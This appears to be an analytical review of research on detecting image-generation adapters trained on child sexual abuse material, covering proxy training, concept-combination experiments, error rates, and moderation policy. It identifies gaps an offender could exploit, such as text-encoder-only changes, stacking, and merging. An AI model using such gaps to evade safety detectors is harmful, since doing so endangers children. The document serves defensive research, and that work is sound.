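Africa and colleagues never ran their detector on a CSAM adapter. They propose that a safety team train a detector on a lawful property related to the prohibited one, such as the apparent age of faces, and then use it to screen uploads. They call this proxy supervision. The argument for it has four premises:

1. CSAM has components, such as a child as the subject and sexual content, that also occur separately in lawful images.
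2. A detector trained on lawful examples of a component responds to that component in new adapters.
3. The detector still responds when the component appears in the prohibited combination.
4. The detector does not respond to lawful uses of the component.

### How well each premise holds up

The American legal definition of CSAM requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, but abuse images don't always show these components in a form that software recognises. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that systems combining nudity detection with age estimation can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), which used data annotated by staff at the Polish hotline Dyżurnet, similarly holds that a model learns only part of what it needs to recognise CSAM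 from adult pornography.

There is good evidence that a detector can recognise a component in new adapters. The leading-direction detector ranked harmless adapters by age almost perfectly, and the classifiers that Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on adult content recognised it in datasets they were not trained on.

Nobody has reported whether an age detector still works on adapters that also contain sexual content. Africa and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their mixture test varied the proportion of children in the training images, but every image was an ordinary face.

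The premise about lawful uses is false for an age detector, because a good one should flag an adapter that a parent trains on family photographs. The 627 adapters on which the detector made no confident errors were unrelated to children.

### Children or adults, ordinary or sexual

A platform might hope to solve this problem by adding a detector for adult sexual content. If both detectors work as intended, they respond as follows:

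| | Ordinary images | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| **Child** | Age detector only | Both detectors |
| **Adult** | Neither | Adult-content detector only |

The age detector can't distinguish CSAM from family portraits, nor can the adult-content detector distinguish it from adult pornography. Requiring both detectors to flag an adapter rules out family portraits and adult pornography but lowers recall. If each detector catches 90% of CSAM adapters and their misses are independent, both will flag only 81%.

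Another problem is that the table describes individual images, but an adapter learns from many. An adapter trained on both family photographs and adult pornography would set off both detectors even though none of its training images was CSAM. Under the definition that Suriyakumar and colleagues use, the correct label is $y = 0$, so flagging the adapter as specialised for CSAM would be a mistake, although it might still be able to generate CSAM.

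The paper's classifier was trained on real CSAM adapters, so it could have learned the combination of children and sexual content directly. However, the paper doesn't report how many of the ordinary adapters depicted children, so it is unclear how well the classifier distinguishes CSAM adapters from those trained on lawful pictures of children. That distinction would matter to an innocent parent. On FLUX, the classifier wrongly flagged a larger share of ordinary adapters than of adult ones. Some of those ordinary adapters may have depicted children, which the researchers could check.

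### How a combination could change the score

An age detector might fail on CSAM adapters even if it is excellent on ordinary faces. Suppose it adds up weighted features of an adapter and flags any total above 1. One can split the total into parts:

$$\text{score} = b + c + s + i$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, $c$ and $s$ are the contributions of the child subject and of sexual content, and $i$ is any extra effect of having both in the same images. Training the detector on ordinary faces gives it information only about $c$. If $b = 0$ and $c = 2$, an adapter trained on family portraits scores 2. If $s = -0.5$ and $i = -0.8$ as well, a CSAM adapter scores 0.7 and the detector misses it. These numbers are invented, but a negative $s$ is plausible. The sexual content in base models' training data presumably showed mostly adults, so sexual content might push the score towards "adult".

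Researchers could lawfully estimate $s$ by running the age detector on adapters trained on adult pornography. They could measure the relevant value of $i$ only on CSAM adapters, but a harmless combination would give some idea of how large such effects tend to be. For example, they could train the detector on faces without glasses and test it on adapters trained on children wearing glasses. Africa and colleagues report neither test.

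Adding up contributions is a reasonable approximation for Gaussian probing when an adapter changes the model only slightly. It works less well for the leading-direction detector, which keeps only the strongest change in each layer. If sexual content produces the strongest change, the detector may lose much of the information about age.

### Proxies tested on real abuse images

Researchers in Brazil, with help from the Federal Police, have used photographs to test whether results on harmless stand-ins carry over. Their classifiers examine pictures rather than adapters, so the findings apply here only by analogy, but the tests included the real target.

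In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to combine the outputs of seven existing models for tasks such as estimating age, detecting nudity and recognising scenes. The police ran tests for them on 2,138 images, of which 836 are CSAM and 286 are adult pornography. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of CSAM images classified correctly and the share of other images classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

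| Models used | Balanced accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|
| Age and gender only | 52–59% |
| Nudity only | 87–91% |
| Best combination | 92% |

The ranges cover two ways of processing the features. On a separate test set, the best combination scored 87%.

Nudity detection seems nearly sufficient mostly because the collection contains so little adult pornography. A detector that flagged every image of CSAM or adult pornography and nothing else would catch all 836 CSAM images and correctly pass 1,016 of the other 1,302, for a balanced accuracy of 89%, even if it could not tell a child from an adult. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the collection may favour nudity detection. A police expert who reviewed the results found that the nudity model placed girls in swimwear close to adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away.

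The small classifier that combined the models had to learn from real CSAM. An earlier system, which combined nudity and age models trained on public data, found only 65% of the CSAM in the same collection. The new system found about 87% in cross-validation, but it also used more kinds of information, so the real examples may not explain the whole improvement. Neither result suggests that two good proxy detectors are enough on their own.

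Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, found that accuracy fell sharply from public to police images even on a task with no sexual component. Their model identifies types of room from five labelled examples of each. When the examples were public photographs, it correctly classified 69% of other public photographs, but its balanced accuracy on police images was only 43%. When the examples were police images, its accuracy on the remaining police images was 63%. These measures aren't strictly comparable, and the police sample had only 374 images, but a few real examples seem to have helped a great deal.

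One reason for the drop may be that the bedrooms in the public dataset differ from those in the target images. Police officers told the researchers that the dataset's bedrooms look as though they came from a magazine. The researchers advise against evaluating a system on proxies alone. This advice probably applies to adapters too, since offenders' training images may differ from the tidy public datasets used in research.

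### Can a model combine what it learned separately?

The proxy argument treats a prohibited category as a combination of lawful parts. Image models can also combine such parts, which is a problem for any detector that looks for training on CSAM. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data prevents such combinations.

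The stand-in for CSAM was a child wearing glasses, with the glasses representing sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they seem.

The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. The best method found 94% of them in one dataset but wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. They used this method to filter two collections of captioned web images, CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, using the Stable Diffusion 1 design.

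Human raters judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

| Model | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 12 | 9 |
| Filtered, with software improving the prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on ordinary pictures of children | 1 more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered |

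Needing 12 tries means that 22% to 24% of the images succeeded, so filtering made the combination harder to produce but did not come close to preventing it. Filtering also made the children look older, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8 in images from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children reversed roughly half or more of that age difference.

Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers used DreamBooth to teach the models what a particular child looks like. That test was small, with three child actors and ten images per child from each model.

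Some of the pictures the filter missed, and some used for fine-tuning, probably showed children already wearing glasses, so it is unclear how much of the success came from combining separate concepts. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predates Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, so its training data was in effect perfectly filtered for that character. No prompt the researchers tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images it generated showed the character wearing glasses.

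Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open models no protection, because anyone can fine-tune them. The evidence is strong for glasses, their harmless stand-in, but weaker for CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while CSAM can involve whole bodies, poses and images without faces. The researchers say they can't confirm that their stand-in behaves like the real target, because the necessary test would be illegal. Their models were also trained at a much smaller scale than commercial ones, though they expect larger datasets to make it easier for models to combine concepts.

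If the result carries over, an adapter trained only on ordinary pictures of children could give a harmful capability to a base model that already knows about adult sexual content. Even a perfect detector of harmful specialisation would pass that adapter, because the adapter itself is not specialised for harmful content.

### What specialisation detectors miss

The same gap exists whenever users stack adapters. Merging adds another difficulty because the uploaded file may contain changes from several sources, and the strongest change may be harmless. Africa and colleagues did not test stacking or repeated fine-tuning.

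The two detectors also don't test what the base model could already do, because they look for differences between adapters loaded on the same base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work on base models alone. Base models are much larger than adapters, and there are far fewer of them, so there would be far fewer labelled examples. This gap matters because Göller and Steinebach found that several unmodified models produced people who looked underage when the prompts specified adults.

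Each new base model also needs its own classifier, and therefore its own labelled adapters. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, about 4.6% of adapters ran on Qwen-Image, Z-Image or the video model Wan. Neither group reports a detector for any of these models. That share is small now, but hobbyists change base models often, and a platform would have no labelled CSAM adapters for a newly released model.

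Mixed-purpose adapters are a different kind of gap because the definition does cover them. If even a few training images are CSAM, the adapter was trained directly on prohibited material. But Africa and colleagues mostly trained adapters on one concept each, and their age classifier usually favoured "child" only when children made up more than half of the images. The test on real CSAM adapters doesn't help fill this gap because the paper doesn't report what else those adapters had learned.

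Finally, neither group has shown that its detector catches CSAM adapters that change only the text encoder. Changes to the text encoder can affect how well a model combines concepts. When Creţu and colleagues gave Sprigatito a meaningless name, the model reliably combined the character with glasses only if the fine-tuning had also changed the text encoder.

### Many harmless adapters or a few real ones

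The two main studies have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Africa and colleagues | Suriyakumar and colleagues, CSAM test |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | About 4,730, all harmless | 126 CSAM adapters and around 1,000 others |
| Are the training images known? | Yes | Not publicly |
| Can researchers vary one factor at a time? | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders rebuild the test? | Largely, from public datasets | No |
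| Does it include the real target? | No | Yes |

Training harmless adapters lets researchers find out why a detector works, because they can change one factor at a time, such as the age of the faces or the captions. They can also rule out poor methods, since a detector that fails on clear, harmless examples is unlikely to do better on CSAM. But success on harmless examples leaves the prohibited combination untested. Training more age adapters would make the age result more precise but reveal almost nothing about how the detector performs on that combination.

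The test on real adapters addresses the combination directly, and its perfect recall is the best evidence that any of these methods can detect CSAM specialisation. But the test can't establish whether the classifier responded to the adapters' content or to their source, and outsiders can't judge this while their provenance is secret.

The two studies' main results are for different detectors, so they can't be combined to show that detection works both in controlled conditions and on the real target. The best link between them is the version of Gaussian probing that Africa and colleagues ran on their own adapters. That version distinguished age groups within a single dataset, which makes it more believable that Gaussian probing responded to content in the CSAM test.

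### What independent replication would need

Outside researchers can't hold the adapters, so they would have to send their code to an organisation that does. The Brazilian groups already work this way with photographs. Coelho and colleagues gave police their code to run on police hardware, and tested on abuse images only once, with the final model. This spared officers extra work with the images and kept the researchers from gradually adjusting their model to suit the test. The police now keep a fixed split of the collection into training and test images for Ernesto and colleagues, so later groups can compare their results directly.

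Outside researchers also need some information about the adapters. *Seeing without Looking* proposes describing abuse datasets to researchers who will never see them, using automatic measurements such as object categories, brightness and sharpness. An organisation holding CSAM adapters could publish a similar summary, giving the number of makers, the base models, the ranks and the parts of the model changed, without revealing where to find the adapters.

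A replication should use CSAM adapters from new makers and ideally from a second organisation, and the researchers should fix the classifier and its threshold beforehand. If the classifier detected all of 59 unrelated adapters, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its recall would be about 95%.

Some of the harmless adapters used for comparison should come from the same sources as the CSAM adapters, so that a detector can't separate the two groups by which website they came from. For example, police may find both kinds on an offender's seized computer. The comparison should also include adapters trained on lawful pictures of children, on adult pornography, and on both together, without any CSAM.

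The organisation could also run the leading-direction detector on the same files, which would take little extra computing.

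## What a platform or investigator can conclude from a flag

Suppose a hosting site receives 100,000 adapters, ten of them specialised for CSAM. (The ten is an invented figure, because nobody knows the true one.) The site's detector finds all ten and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990. A moderator who picks one of the roughly 1,010 flagged adapters at random has about a 1% chance of picking a harmful one. The false positive rate makes a great difference:

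| False positive rate | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 4% | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |

The last row is realistic for some models, since Suriyakumar and colleagues' classifier for FLUX wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary adapters.

The invented prevalence matters just as much. If 100 adapters were harmful instead of ten, 9% of the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%. In October 2024, Thorn reported that CivitAI was removing about 5 to 10 problematic models a month, and Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a month in which the site's users trained hundreds of thousands of adapters. So ten in 100,000 is not an absurd guess, but the removals include only models that somebody noticed.

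A high AUROC doesn't prevent this problem, because it measures how often a harmful adapter outscores a single harmless one, while a moderator has to deal with all the harmless ones. With an AUROC of 0.99, on average 1% of the harmless adapters score higher than a harmful one. On this site, that means moderators working down from the highest score would examine an average of about 1,000 harmless adapters before reaching a given harmful one.

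It is also hard to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.1%. Even if the detector flagged no harmless adapters, a test would need about 3,000 of them to put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate at 0.1%. Suriyakumar and colleagues had around 1,000 in their CSAM test.

Amazon had the same problem with images. After scanning billions of files from its training data, it reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. If it scanned at least a billion files, its false positive rate was at most about 0.1%, as in the best row of the table. Amazon could correct the mistake because its reviewers could look at the images, whereas a moderator with a flagged adapter has no image to check.

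### Combining signals

One way to make a flag more informative is to add other evidence. Let $H$ mean that an adapter is harmful and $E$ that a detector flagged it. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which for a flag is the recall divided by the false positive rate. In the example, the odds before the test are about 1 to 10,000. A recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 1% give a likelihood ratio of 100, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 100.

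If a second detector with the same recall and false positive rate also flags the adapter, multiplying the odds by 100 again gives even odds, or a 50% chance that the adapter is harmful. This holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake family photographs for CSAM, the second might flag half of the harmless adapters that the first flagged. Its likelihood ratio among adapters the first flagged would then be only 100% divided by 50%, or 2, and the odds would rise to 2 to 100.

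| Detectors that flag the adapter | Harmful adapters | Harmless adapters | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only required | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both required, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both required, half the mistakes shared | 10 | 500 | 2% |

A site can measure this overlap without any CSAM by running both detectors on the same harmless uploads and counting how many both flag. The uploads should include many adapters trained on lawful pictures of children, because those are the ones both detectors are most likely to flag by mistake.

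Africa and colleagues measured the gain from combining weights and activations on the 860 harmless adapters they had used to compare the two:

| Method | AUROC | Right category named |
|---|---|---|
| Leading direction of the weights | 0.975 | 74% |
| Gaussian probing | 0.986 | 82% |
| Both, combined in three ways | 0.993–0.995 | 88–90% |

The three ways of combining the methods were training one classifier on both sets of numbers, averaging the probabilities from two classifiers, and using the answer from whichever classifier was more confident. The classifier trained on the weights was more confident for 52% of the adapters. All three combinations did better than using the best single method for each subject, which scored 0.988 and would require knowing the subject in advance. The two methods therefore misclassify partly different adapters, even within the same subject.

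The researchers call this an analysis, not a deployed pipeline. The gain may be smaller for CSAM, as they reported no combined result for the age of faces or for adapters that contain sexual content. AUROC also doesn't measure how many mistakes the two methods share at the strict threshold a platform would need.

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (February 2026) proposes a framework with four layers:

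- Embedding analysis looks for changes in how the model represents concepts.
- Trajectory classification examines the latents as the model denoises them.
- Parameter inspection examines the weights.
- Neural network encoding presumably reduces a network to a compact code that a classifier can compare with others.

Using four layers is sensible because each might catch something that another misses. However, the framework was proposed without controlled experiments, so nobody knows any layer's error rate or how much the layers' errors overlap. Some overlap is likely because all four layers examine the effects of the same fine-tuning.

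### The same flag in a police investigation

Police usually start with higher odds that an adapter is specialised for CSAM. Suppose this is true of one in five adapters found on computers that also contain CSAM (another invented figure). The odds before the test are then 1 to 4. With a likelihood ratio of 100, a flag raises them to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

That ratio may be too generous, because the harmless adapters on an offender's computer are not typical uploads. Many could be for adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of these adapters, its likelihood ratio is 10 and the chance falls to 71%. An investigator therefore needs a false positive rate measured on similar adapters, not the average for a hosting site.

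Even a correct flag shows only what somebody trained the adapter on. The owner of the computer where the adapter was found may have downloaded it from someone else. Training images or captions on the same computer would be much stronger evidence against the owner. The flag is probably most useful for deciding which files to examine first.

### Hold, restrict, refer or remove

A platform can respond to a flag by holding the upload unpublished until someone has checked it. A single high score can justify this because a mistake only delays an innocent uploader. At a false positive rate of 1%, the platform would delay about one harmless upload in a hundred.

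A moderator can't confirm the flag by generating an image. They can read the adapter's page and any captions in the file header, examine the sample images, look at the account's other uploads, and ask the uploader what they trained the adapter on. For example, a children's book illustrator could send in their drawings, and the site could use the membership test that Joseph and Hoshen describe to check whether the adapter was trained on them. A match would not prove that the illustrator used no other pictures, but it would make an innocent explanation more believable.

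If the flag is still in doubt, someone with legal authority has to resolve it. According to Kale and colleagues, police can lawfully generate images to test a model. British testers could do the same once the new defence is operating. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI commits to assessing models before hosting them, working with law enforcement where possible so that the tests are legal and safe. Police with grounds for a search could also look for the training images, which would settle whether $y = 1$ more directly than any test of the adapter. None of these routes could handle 1,000 flags, so the site has to discard most of the false flags first.

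Restricting an adapter means letting people use it only on the platform's own servers, where the platform can filter prompts and images. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that CivitAI does this with certain models. Restriction is reasonable for a general-purpose model that someone might misuse, but it is a poor response to an adapter that someone probably trained on CSAM, because the platform would then be running the adapter itself.

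Before referring a case to the police, a platform should have evidence about a person or a purpose as well as a score. If only one flag in a hundred is right, referring every flag would send investigators 99 harmless adapters for each harmful one. Amazon's retracted reports show how mistaken reports in large numbers can distort a hotline's figures. An uploader's statement that an adapter makes abuse images, or a set of accounts sharing similar files, gives investigators a lead. If a platform finds actual CSAM among the sample images, however, American law requires it to report the material whatever the detector's score.

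A private site can enforce its own rules, so it doesn't need proof to a criminal standard to remove an adapter. But a site that removed every flagged adapter in the opening example would delete 1,000 harmless ones along with ten harmful ones. It would be fairer to remove an adapter after the check has found supporting evidence, or when the uploader refuses to explain a very high score.

Removing a model from one platform also doesn't keep it off others. The people who moved CivitAI's deleted models of real people to Hugging Face apparently tried to hide what the models were for. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) still matched them to the originals with the help of file hashes that researchers had saved. Platforms could likewise share hashes of confirmed CSAM adapters to detect reuploads, though only exact copies would match.

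### What platforms and police do now

CivitAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it uses automated tools to check a model's metadata, tags, filenames and images for signs of minors, and that human moderators also review models. It said it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abusive images of children, and that 15 of those returned with safeguards added. Portnoff and Simpson did not independently verify this account.

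At the time of that report, CivitAI did not assess new models for this capability before hosting them. It was researching a system that would run models on predefined prompts and check the outputs with software, and it expected to launch a trial version in 2025. Such a system would have the usual drawbacks of prompting. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that CivitAI still relied on notifications from users and outsiders to find harmful models.

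A site's rules are also weak evidence of what is available there. Requests for deepfakes of real people were still on CivitAI in early 2026, months after the site banned them, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

The most detailed recent evidence on Hugging Face concerns its Spaces, which are small web apps that run models. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined widely used Spaces and found evidence of safeguards in only 3% of those it audited. The researchers also set up their own Spaces that recorded requests without generating anything, which let them measure demand for abuse images without making any. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and they report that 6.7% targeted a minor.

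IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* notes that Hugging Face's policies already prohibit underage nudity and non-consensual sexual imagery. AI Forensics wants the company to enforce them by filtering prompts and scanning outputs, but neither measure would apply to adapters that people download.

Adapter detectors may already be in use. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that some organisations might start deploying Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn when the paper came out, but did not name them. Zewe writes that hosting sites could use the method to block uploads and police could use it to test models. More recently, Business Standard reported that OpenAI is giving specialist child-safety police units in the United States AI tools and training, but the first tool is for reviewing long chat logs and legal records, not for testing models.

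### Child protection or censorship?

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* argues that hosting sites should remove both models trained on CSAM and models capable of creating it. The argument for removing the latter is that a child in a generated image suffers the same harm however the model learned to make it. Generated images can also make it harder for police to identify real victims. A site that waited for evidence of training on CSAM would leave other dangerous models available.

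This is difficult because so many models have the capability. Portnoff and Simpson include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, and say CivitAI has yet to deal with such models. Removing just the Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues would take down about 2,500 files, most of them presumably harmless. CivitAI already uses small add-ons to suppress the unwanted capability when models run on its own servers, and hopes to extend this less drastic measure to all the models it hosts. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that many studies have found weaknesses in this kind of safeguard when users have the model's weights.

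They also warn that automated filtering could become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. Their method isn't specific to CSAM, and they suggest that sites also use it to correct adult labels that uploaders got wrong. With different training examples, a site could use it to look for almost any subject it wanted to ban.

Sites do come under pressure to ban more. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that CivitAI prohibited depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes after payment companies pressed it to. Much of this would be lawful as fiction about adults. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that CivitAI again cited payment processors, along with new legislation, when it banned models of real people. That ban protects many women from deepfakes, but it presumably also covers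 models whose subjects consented.

CivitAI made these decisions without a detector that reads weights or activations, but a good detector would make any such ban easier to enforce, especially against uploaders who describe their models vaguely.

The censorship objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only adapters trained on CSAM. The training material is illegal, so the rule can catch lawful work only by mistake. Mistakes would still fall heavily on people who draw or photograph children for innocent reasons, and a site that adopts such a rule should let them appeal to a human reviewer. A rule based on what an adapter can generate needs more justification, because it removes lawful work even when the detector is right.

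### Publishing a detector's weaknesses

Suriyakumar and colleagues want private reports of weaknesses in Gaussian probing to include a detailed description, a working demonstration and any plans to publish. They encourage publication once every current user has the fix. The argument for this kind of secrecy, which Africa and colleagues also practise, is that platforms might need weeks to respond to a published technique, while offenders could use it immediately because they can alter an adapter at home as often as necessary before uploading it.

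Tech Policy Press argues the opposite for tools that detect abuse images, because moderators who know where a classifier fails can add other safeguards there. Without that knowledge, they may set the wrong threshold or send the wrong cases to human reviewers, and may eventually give up on the tool. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier that covers known limitations and performance across demographic groups.

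Researchers can resolve part of this disagreement by publishing the error rates that platforms need, for each base model and each kind of adapter, and keeping private the techniques that offenders need for changing a file. They can't always separate the two, because offenders can use a table showing that a detector misses one kind of adapter to choose which kind to make. In that case, publishing the weakness together with a remedy is a reasonable compromise, if a remedy exists.

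Private reporting works less well when a weakness can't be fixed. The scheme that Suriyakumar and colleagues describe sets no deadline for a fix, so such a weakness could stay secret while platforms continued to trust low scores.
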